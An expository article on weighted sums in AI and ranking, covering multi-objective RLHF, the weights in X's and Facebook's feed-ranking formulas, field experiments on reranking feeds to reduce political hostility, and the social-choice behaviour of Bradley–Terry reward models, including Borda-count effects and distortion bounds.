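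Lu and colleagues' method had mixed results. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, it raised accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent and shortened the average reply from 701 tokens to 619. With equal weights, accuracy fell slightly, from 83.2 to 82.5 per cent. With weights that favoured efficiency, accuracy rose by 0.3 points but replies grew from 650 tokens to 731, although those weights were meant to encourage shorter replies. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra reward can make updates too aggressive.

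Li and colleagues combine gradients instead of scores. They build on an existing algorithm that searches for a parameter change that improves every goal at once, and stops when none exists. That algorithm tends to favour goals the model has nearly reached, because their gradients are small, so Li and colleagues first rescale each gradient by its length.

Li and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF, which maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. On one dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.0 for helpfulness and 1.8 for harmlessness after Safe RLHF, and 7.5 and 7.9 after their method. Training for helpfulness alone gave 9.5 and −11.8. Computing a full gradient for every goal would need too much memory, so they used only the gradients of the network's last layer. To let users set priorities, they went back to fixed weights and added the rescaled gradients together.

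*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) keeps linear weights but applies them later. PPO normally limits how strongly a single update can push the policy, and this method applies that limit to each goal separately before adding the weighted results. In the paper's simulated control tasks, the gradients of different goals pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps, and adding the goals together early removed 60 to 65 per cent of the total size of the advantages.

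Some of that cancellation is what a weighted sum should produce, because an action that helps one goal as much as it harms another deserves little credit. The new method found better sets of trade-offs than earlier ones on the standard benchmarks. Ambadkar and colleagues also added a term that rewards the policy for behaving differently under different weights, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the later weighting. But their results suggest that some failures of weighted sums come from how the training algorithm handles the sum, and that developers can fix these without giving up linear weights.

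## Weighted sums of predicted reactions in social media feeds

Social media companies rank posts with the same kind of weighted sum, but of predicted reactions instead of rewards. When somebody opens X (formerly Twitter), its software estimates how likely that person is to like, reply to, share or report each of many posts. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds the results into one score per post, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The weights determine how much a likely reply counts compared with a likely like, and how far it offsets the risk of a report.

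### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X (2026) describes how it builds its default feed, called For You, in the documentation that accompanies its code. The main steps are these.

1. Gather candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has responded to before.
2. Remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
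3. Predict the probability of each possible reaction to each remaining post.
4. Multiply each probability by a fixed weight and add the results: score = Σ wᵢ P(reactionᵢ).
5. Adjust the scores, sort the posts and keep the top ones.

X narrows a few thousand posts to the 35 that reach the user, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's guide to the code that X released in August 2026. Meta's *Ranking and Content* describes a similar process for Facebook, which gathers the available posts and uses thousands of signals to predict what each user will find interesting.

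The predictions in step 3 need a large neural network, so X reuses them. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. Transformers normally let each item in the input affect how the network processes the others, but X blocks this between candidate posts, so a post's score depends only on the post and the user. According to the documentation, this makes scores "consistent and cacheable". JOPR found that X stores up to 750 scored posts for 180 seconds, and a user who refreshes the feed within that time can get a new selection without another run of the network.

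Scoring each post alone ignores how posts affect one another. A fifth report of the same football result adds little to a feed that already has four. Accounting for these effects means choosing the posts as a set, but there are about 5 × 10⁶⁴ ways to pick 35 posts from 1,000, too many to check one by one. If the value of a feed is instead defined as the sum of its posts' separate scores, a computer can find the best set by sorting the posts by score and taking the top 35.

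One workable method between these extremes is a greedy algorithm, which picks the best post, then the post that adds most to the first, and so on. If an extra post never makes a feed worse, and adds less the more the feed already contains, a classic theorem guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible value. Approximate joint selection is therefore computationally feasible, at least for a short list of candidates.

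### The weights that X has published

Twitter published its formula in 2023, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called a first for a major platform. He noted that the weights were stored separately from the main code because engineers adjust them often. When X released new code in January 2026, it named 15 predicted reactions but withheld their weights (PPC Land, 2026). The August 2026 release included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

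The table compares the two published sets of weights. The 2023 figures come from a list by the software vendor PostEverywhere. The later figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), which reproduces them from X's repository. JOPR's reading of the code and a summary by Social Media Today agree with the main figures.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
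| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | none listed |
| Copying the link to share it | none listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | included in −74 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | included in −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X has changed some weights since then. Peter Mick, an X user who follows each release, lists the values for early December 2026 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The weight on a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight on "not interested" had moved from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. The first two steps each increased the penalty by exactly 10 per cent and the last by 5 per cent, so somebody was probably adjusting it gradually and watching the results. The weights on copied links and reports were unchanged from August.

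Only the ratios between weights affect a weighted sum's ranking, so the changes partly offset each other. The "not interested" penalty grew in absolute terms and relative to the weight of a copied link, but it fell from 86 times the weight of a like in August to 79 times in December.

The 2023 formula rewarded clicking into a post's conversation and staying for at least two minutes, but apparently not pausing on a post while scrolling. Narayanan approved of that omission because rewarding such involuntary reactions promotes posts that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula does count time spent looking at a post, adding 0.004 per predicted second. At face value, ten predicted seconds add as much to a score as an 8 per cent chance of a like, although JOPR warns that the scale of the model's predictions affects how the two actually compare.

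### Scoring two posts by hand

Suppose a feed could show a user either a notice about a road closure or a post insulting a political party. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are from August 2026. The example leaves out the other reactions.

| Reaction | Weight | Notice: probability | Notice: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 | 4% | 0.020 |
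| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.4% | −0.173 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| **Total** | | | **0.122** | | **0.140** |

The insult ranks higher because the user is likely to argue with it. If only the weights on likes and "not interested" change to their December values, the notice scores 0.126 and the insult 0.099, so the order reverses even though the posts and the user are the same.

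JOPR explains that X multiplies the weights by the probability that a particular user will react, and doesn't count the reactions a post has already received. Many people were therefore wrong to conclude, after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure they got by dividing 234 by 0.5. In the example, the risk of a report lowers the insult's score by 0.047 points, which a like probability of about 9 per cent would offset.

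A comment in X's code explains that the weights reflect both how much X values a reaction and how often people have that reaction. Reports are rare, so without a large weight their tiny probabilities would hardly affect the order of the feed. This makes it hard to infer X's priorities from the weights. A mute has almost twice the weight of a block, for example, but that doesn't prove X considers a mute worse. A reaction's influence on the order depends on its weight multiplied by how much its probability varies between posts, and X has published only the weights.

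The formula still embeds several value judgments. Enough predicted replies can offset a high predicted risk of complaints, and a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. X has started to address a related problem by labelling posts that fish for replies, and it says in its description of the label that predicted replies to such posts don't count in the ranking. Mick could not confirm that this was in force, because one of the switches that control it is not in the public code.

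The sum also leaves out everyone except the person looking at the feed. Amnesty International (2025) examined X's published code after the UK riots of 2024. The riots followed false claims online that a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker had carried out a fatal attack, and mobs targeted mosques, refugee shelters, and Asian, Black and Muslim communities. Code can't show how much the ranking contributed to the violence. But when a formula adds up only one viewer's predicted reactions, harm to the people a post is about lowers the post's score only if it makes the viewer less likely to engage.

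### What happens after the sum

JOPR lists five adjustments that X makes to the ranking after it computes the posts' weighted sums. One compresses negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, which keeps the worst posts at the bottom. Another gives some new posts by little-known authors a chance to appear. A third multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. The same multiplier applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.

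The adjustment for author diversity stops one prolific account from filling the feed. If k posts by the same author already rank higher, X multiplies a post's score by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

The author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third about 44 per cent, and the multiplier never falls below a quarter. If the person who posted the insult had written three such posts, each with a sum of 0.140, their scores would become 0.140, 0.088 and 0.061. The road notice, at 0.122, would then rank above the second and third.

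The last adjustment promotes variety with a determinantal point process, a formula that values a set of posts by their scores and their dissimilarity. In its standard form, the value of a pair with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s is

q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

Two copies of the same post have a similarity of 1, so the pair gets a value of zero however high the posts' scores are. X applies its version of this method to roughly the top 150 posts, with a setting that controls how much variety counts relative to score. It then sorts the chosen posts by score again.

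Both diversity adjustments make a post's position depend on the other posts in the feed. This is practical because X runs the neural network on each post separately, then compares posts at the end using arithmetic that takes much less computation. The design corrects one of the obvious defects of scoring posts separately while avoiding most of the extra computation needed to score them together.

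### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Facebook's history is better evidence of what happens when a company changes its weights. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". In 2021 the Wall Street Journal, using internal documents disclosed by the former employee Frances Haugen, reported how many points Facebook assigned to different interactions. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted these points based on how closely the two people interacting were connected.

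The stated aim was to encourage contact between friends and family. Long comments are plausible evidence of such contact, but they can also come from a quarrel. The Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they published. One party's team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. The ranking formula had given parties an incentive to write different posts, and nobody can detect that effect by re-scoring old posts with new weights.

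The angry emoji is the clearest case. The Washington Post reported from the same disclosures that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the angry emoji's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

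Newspapers reported these findings from internal documents without giving the full design or the size of the effects, so the findings deserve less confidence than a published experiment. They are important here because the alternative required no extra computation, since Facebook only changed one number. Computational convenience therefore can't explain why the anger reaction kept its extra weight for three years. If activity really was unaffected, a loss of engagement can't justify the delay either, though Facebook would have needed to run the test to know that.

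### Experiments with other rankings

Outside researchers can't change a platform's weights, but they can reorder the feeds of volunteers. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Tsai, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) describes browser extensions that intercept a feed as it loads and rerank it before the user sees it. The method works on people's real feeds without the company's cooperation, but only in a web browser and only on posts the platform has already selected.

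*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), by Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and asked them questions about each of roughly ten posts from their personalized feed and ten from a chronological feed of the newest posts by accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of those in the personalized feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of political posts in the personalized feed and 38 per cent in the chronological feed.

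Users slightly preferred the personalized selection overall, but not its political posts. Milli and colleagues therefore built a third feed from the same posts, ranked by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. It contained less anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove criticism of the user's own side, so it could strengthen echo chambers. Ranking by what people say they want, like ranking by clicks, favors some values over others. The study measured feed content and users' immediate responses, so it could not show whether a different ranking would change their attitudes over time.

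In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues tested whether changing the order of posts affects how people feel about the opposing party. They ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, while control groups kept their normal order.

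Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compared these differences to about three years of change in such feelings in the United States. Feelings moved in opposite directions when people saw fewer or more hostile posts, which is good evidence that these posts affect how people feel about opponents, but ten days is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

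*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a longer and larger test, in which 9,386 people used a browser extension for six months around the same election. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. One ranking replaced political posts with surprising ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

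On average, the five alternative rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale. The effect is small, but a platform could apply such a ranking to everyone. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X.

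In earlier experiments during the 2020 US election, Meta and academics tested several changes to Facebook and Instagram, including a chronological feed, fewer reshares and less content from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* notes that these changes had no detectable effect on polarization. This may be because they changed the source or order of posts without singling out hostile ones. For example, users with a chronological feed would still see insults if they followed people who posted them.

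Turning off a ranking algorithm may also not undo its effects. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes a study of nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the For You feed made political opinions more conservative. The shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. If the algorithm leads users to follow new accounts, posts from those accounts will keep appearing in their feeds after it is turned off, and an experiment that only switches the algorithm off will underestimate its influence.

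### Ranking by agreement across divides

Another group of methods, called bridging-based ranking, rewards posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Suppose a platform has two equally large political camps. Post P wins approval from 60 per cent of the first camp and 5 per cent of the second, and Post Q wins approval from 25 per cent of each.

| Post | First camp | Second camp | Average | Product |
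|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 5% | **32.5%** | 3.0% |
| Q | 25% | 25% | 25% | **6.3%** |

Ranking by average approval puts P first, and ranking by the product puts Q first. Polis, a tool for public consultations, uses a product of this kind to find statements that several groups of participants support. The product is easy to compute, but somebody has to identify the groups, and enough members of each must have voted.

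X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts. Its model predicts how user u will rate note n as

rating = μ + hᵤ + hₙ + fᵤfₙ

where μ is the overall average, hᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be and hₙ is how helpful the note is to raters in general. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale that the software works out from past ratings, and that in practice often resembles political viewpoint. If only one side likes a note, the product fᵤfₙ explains most of its support and hₙ stays low. X's basic rule shows a note publicly when hₙ is at least 0.40, which normally requires support from both ends of the scale.

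This takes more data than counting likes, because the model needs many ratings from people whose past disagreements it can compare. It is feasible for thousands of notes but harder to apply to every new post. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) instead uses classifiers to score the text of each comment for qualities such as curiosity, so the platform needs no voting history. Readers found the re-ranked discussions more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

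Bridging also has a non-computational drawback because it gives each camp something close to a veto. A post documenting the mistreatment of one group may rank low because the other group dislikes hearing about it. *Signal Boost Autumn 2025* (2025) describes a simulation in which bridging reduced polarization but made the distribution of followers slightly more unequal. The users in that simulation were language models, so it is weaker evidence than the field experiments.

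### Commercial motive or convenience

X cites convenience as a reason for parts of its design. Its documentation says that scoring posts separately lets it cache the scores, and that learning relevance from users' behaviour instead of hand-written features greatly simplified its data pipelines and servers. Neither reason explains why the score should measure engagement. A network could predict whether a user will later be glad to have seen a post, and X could cache that prediction just as easily.

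Some alternatives would take less computation. A platform has to predict the chance of a like separately for each user, but a hostility score like the one in Piccardi's experiment depends only on the post, so the platform could compute it once and use it for everybody. Ranking by time takes the least computation, but in Meta's 2020 experiment, people given a chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. Companies that earn money from advertising therefore have a reason to pay for a large neural network instead, and an analysis republished by New York University's CSMaP describes Twitter's ranking system as central to how the company makes money.

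More direct evidence of commercial influence comes from the 2023 code, which Narayanan found multiplied the scores of posts by paying subscribers by between 2 and 4. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook employees proposed in 2020 to stop boosting posts that the software predicted would produce long chains of reshares. The company had already done this for political and health posts. According to an internal email, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, did not want to extend the change if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions. By then the company was protecting a metric it had invented two years earlier as a proxy for something else, which is a slightly different motive from profit.

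Convenience has its strongest influence through the data. Platforms record billions of likes, replies and viewing times as a by-product of running the service, but they have to interrupt people to ask whether a post was worth their time. Engagement is therefore the easiest thing to predict, but it is also profitable, so it is hard to tell which reason leads platforms to optimize it. The study of news comments mentions that YouTube has long used survey answers about viewers' satisfaction in its recommendations. A platform can work around the shortage of such answers by training a model on a small sample and adding its prediction to the sum as another term. The company would still have to choose that term's weight and decide how much engagement it was willing to lose.

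## Bradley–Terry reward models

A platform that ranks posts by predicted reactions uses data it already records. Developers who train chatbots with RLHF instead pay people, called annotators, to choose between pairs of replies, and the Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. For a given prompt, it assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring reply y to reply z is

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

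and r(y) is the score of reply y. Two replies with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. A reply with a lead of 1 point wins 73 per cent, and one with a lead of 3 points wins 95 per cent.

The model gives each reply a single score for all annotators. Combining their choices averages out mistakes when annotators disagree out of carelessness. But when they want different things, fitting the scores combines their conflicting preferences using the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda described in eighteenth-century France.

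### From chess players to chatbots

Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 to rank chess players. In the English translation, *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), he writes that counting wins works well when everyone plays everyone else equally often, but fails for tournaments that break off early. Zermelo gave each player a strength u and set the chance that player 1 beats player 2 at u₁/(u₁ + u₂), which is the formula above with r = ln u. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, observes that Zermelo simply asserted this formula. Zermelo also proved that when all players meet equally often, their fitted strengths rank them in the same order as their total scores. Arpad Elo's later chess rating system is based on the same model, with changes that keep the computation simple for large numbers of players.

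Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. Bradley worked at an agricultural research station in Virginia, where he wrote *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*. In *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982), he explains that because people's senses tire, they judge tastes and smells more easily when they try only a few samples at a time. He calls the formula a "heuristic extension" of the ordinary statistics of two-way choices and says the fitting procedure is easy to program. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which uses the normal curve, gives very similar results. Bradley preferred his own because more extensions of it existed.

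The main difficulty with chatbots already appears in an example from the 1952 paper. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs fed one of three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The table shows how often they preferred each diet.

| Diet | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The two judges disagreed about the diets, and pooling their data hid this. Judge 1 disliked the diet that Judge 2 liked best, and Bradley's test statistic for disagreement between the judges is 8.50. In the pooled data, diet seems hardly to matter, since his statistic for a difference between diets is 1.07, well below the usual significance threshold of 5.99. Anyone can run the same test for disagreement on chatbot data if they know who made each choice and have enough choices from each person.

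*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen later justifications for the formula. One is an axiom by the psychologist Duncan Luce, which implies that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what else is available. Hamilton recalls that when asked at a conference why he had used this model instead of Thurstone's, he could only mumble something about "analytic niceness and simplicity". Most of the justifications concern how choices between items behave and are not arguments for using the formula to combine the wishes of people who want different things.

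Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley–Terry model to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They asked for comparisons because people in some tasks found these easier to give than numerical scores. They cited Bradley and Terry for the formula and compared the scores to Elo ratings. They treated inconsistent answers as noise by assuming that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time.

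OpenAI used the same formula for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues, describes asking contractors to rank four to nine replies to a prompt and splitting each ranking into pairs. Nine replies make 36 pairs, but the reward model only has to process each reply once. To save money, the researchers had only one contractor label most comparisons. They acknowledged that more labels would have helped to reveal disagreements, and that following the average preference may not be desirable where contractors disagree. Developers thus said that they chose comparisons for ease and single labels for cost, but they said little about why the formula, which they adopted along with the comparison method, should settle disagreements.

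### Why the scores are easy to fit

To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss that adds up, over all comparisons,

ln(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(other))))

Bradley–Terry reward models are trained with the logistic loss used for classifiers, where the margin is the preferred reply's score minus the other reply's. The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

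The loss is convex in the scores, so it is easy to minimize. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the solution is unique, up to adding the same constant to every score, as long as each reply wins at least one comparison with every other. When a neural network computes the scores, the loss is no longer convex in the network's parameters, but it still has a smooth gradient that training can follow.

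Because the reward model gives each reply a single score, it can also rank 100 replies with 100 evaluations, whereas judging every pair would take 4,950. The training data can consist of one quick judgement from each annotator, with no record of who gave it.

### How the fit resolves disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when annotators disagree, Bradley–Terry reward models rank replies by Borda score, the share of comparisons a reply wins against randomly drawn alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the central equation to Zermelo and gives a short proof.

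Fix a prompt, and let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Suppose that the data are unlimited, that the reward model can give each reply any score, and that both replies in a comparison come at random from the same pool. If r(y) rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)]

At the minimum, this is zero for every reply, so the model's predicted average win rate for y equals y's actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z, so that the Borda score of y is f(r(y)). Since σ is strictly increasing, so is f. The reward model therefore ranks replies in the same order as their Borda scores.

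Suppose 55 per cent of annotators rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. But each reply's average predicted win rate matches its actual average. For example, A's two predictions add up to 110 per cent, as do its two actual results. These averages are the Borda scores, which are 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C. The reward model therefore puts B first, and more data would not change that.

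A is the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the other replies. If developers leave out C, only the comparison between A and B remains, and the reward model puts A first.

### Whether A or B should win

More than half of the annotators think A is the best reply, so A would win a direct vote against B or C. It also seems odd for C to affect the choice between A and B when every annotator considers C worse than B.

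On the other hand, 45 per cent of annotators rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. If each person's satisfaction is 1 for their favourite, 0.5 for the next and 0 for the last, average satisfaction equals the Borda score, so B is well ahead. A defender of Borda's rule can also argue that C is useful evidence, because the minority prefers even C to A and so probably dislikes A more than the majority dislikes B. Critics reply, as Halpern and colleagues note, that the rule rewards bland answers that offend nobody.

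B's broad acceptability is attractive for an assistant that gives everyone the same reply. The dependence on C is harder to defend, since C may be in the comparison only because a model happened to generate it.

Borda's rule can also reward dishonesty. Suppose the 45 per cent really rank the replies B, A, C. If they answer honestly, A wins with a Borda score of 0.775 to B's 0.725. If they pretend to rank A last, the result is the same as in the original example and B wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. A paid contractor has little reason to do this, but a campaign group that rates a chatbot's political answers might.

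A routine step in preparing the data can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. A majority of 51 per cent then counts the same as one of 99 per cent. Fitting the model to these labels produces Copeland's rule, which ranks replies by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first, which reverses the earlier decision between A and B.

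### Near-duplicate replies

Language models tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Suppose the pool in the example also contains eight paraphrases of B, and annotators split evenly between any two versions. A still wins 55 per cent of its comparisons. Most of B's comparisons are now with its own paraphrases, so its Borda score falls from 0.725 to 0.545. The reward model now ranks A first, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed.

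According to Halpern and colleagues, Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved in 2025 that near-duplicate replies can skew Bradley–Terry reward models. Procaccia's group proposed weighting each reply by the share of possible replies that are closer to it than to any other reply in the dataset, so that replies with many near-duplicates count for less. The weighted loss is hardly more difficult to minimize than the unweighted one. But someone must first decide how to measure the distance between replies, and that decision depends partly on values. For example, people may disagree about whether a blunt refusal and a polite one are near-duplicates.

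### Strong and weak preferences

A choice between two replies shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 20 points, including it raises the average benefit by 3.2 points. But replies that include it lose 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

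Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda's rule is equivalent to replacing each person's utility for a reply with its percentile among that person's own utilities, then averaging across people. A student who desperately needs the grant can't push it above the 100th percentile. This limits the influence of fanatics as well as the needy, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

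RLHF uses the logarithms of the strengths that a Bradley–Terry model assigns to replies as rewards. Bradley and Terry wrote that these logarithms lie on a linear scale and recommended using them for any comparison of items, in a passage quoted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*. A gap on this scale measures how lopsided people's choices were, though the scores can look like measures of benefit. If almost everyone slightly prefers one reply, it gets a large lead, and if people split evenly between two replies that they feel strongly about, neither gets a lead.

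No fitting method can recover the missing information in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method of turning comparisons into scores, even with unlimited comparisons, there is some population for which the method ranks replies differently from average utility. They also show that Borda's rule agrees with average utility when people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every reply and are independent between replies. That condition is plausible for careless clicking but not for the Pell Grant, where the disagreement is concentrated on one topic.

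With one comparison from each annotator, a population that is indifferent between two replies looks the same as one that splits evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell such populations apart. Developers could then optimize whichever measure of welfare they wanted. The time people take to choose also carries some information about how much they care, and software can record it with almost no extra effort.

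### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

A Bradley–Terry model that fits a separate score to each reply never ranks a reply below one that everybody considers worse. Real reward models must also score new replies, so they compute scores from features of the text, and this guarantee can fail. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that it can fail for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features.

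*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a small example, which the following numbers fit. Three replies have two features each, and the only annotator values a reply at half its first feature plus all of its second.

| Reply | Features | Value to the annotator | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
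| E | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| F | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The reward must also be a weighted sum of the two features, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature. D then scores well above E and F, which lowers the loss in two of the three comparisons. F scores below E even though the annotator preferred F, but their features are so similar that this mistake adds little to the loss.

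This example limits the size of the weights. Disagreement among annotators has the same effect without an explicit limit. Larger weights increase the loss on every comparison where the model's ranking contradicts an annotator's, so minimizing the total loss keeps the weights small and favors the comparisons that affect the total most. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded parameters. They prove that it holds for linear rewards in an idealized setting where the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly.

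These proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often a working reward model overrules everyone. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy provide some real data in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026). They used 2,710 elections from an experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each election, five people ranked four AI-written statements. The researchers repeatedly sampled 500 of these elections, described each statement by 768 features and fitted linear rewards in two ways.

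Their own method adds a separate adjustment to each statement's score so that the adjusted scores can match every unanimous choice and as many majority choices as cycles allow. It minimizes the total size of the adjustments plus a penalty for each comparison the linear part gets wrong, then discards the adjustments and keeps the linear part. The table shows how many pairs each reward ranked in the wrong order.

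| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 seconds |
| New method | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 722 seconds |

Some of the reversed majorities are not errors by Bradley–Terry's own standard, since Borda's rule can overrule a majority, but this doesn't justify reversing unanimous pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals in the same comparisons they had used for fitting. With 768 adjustable weights for 2,000 statements, a method designed to avoid reversals should do well on those comparisons, so the result doesn't establish that the new method would rank unfamiliar statements better. The result does show that Bradley–Terry isn't always the quickest option, but developers couldn't simply substitute the new method when they train a whole neural network as a reward model, because it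 is a linear program that needs fixed features.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues used distortion to measure how much average utility a method can lose by relying on comparisons. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In their analysis, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. Someone with utilities u(x) and u(y) for replies x and y prefers x with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. With β = 5, a person picks the better reply 99.3 per cent of the time if the utility gap is 1 and 73 per cent of the time if it is 0.2.

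Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that β = 5 and that 1 per cent of people value reply X at 1 and every other reply at 0. The remaining 99 per cent value X at 0 and every other reply at 0.004. Each person in the large group chooses almost at random, with a tiny bias against X, and the strong support of the small group almost exactly cancels that bias. Every comparison therefore comes out even. If there are many replies, no method that sees only these results has much chance of finding X, although its average utility of 0.01 is about 2.5 times that of any other reply. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes one comparison, the distortion of every method is at least

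(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 for larger values. They then compared two training methods with this minimum. One is RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model, and the other is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on comparisons without converting them to scores. The table gives approximate results for large β.

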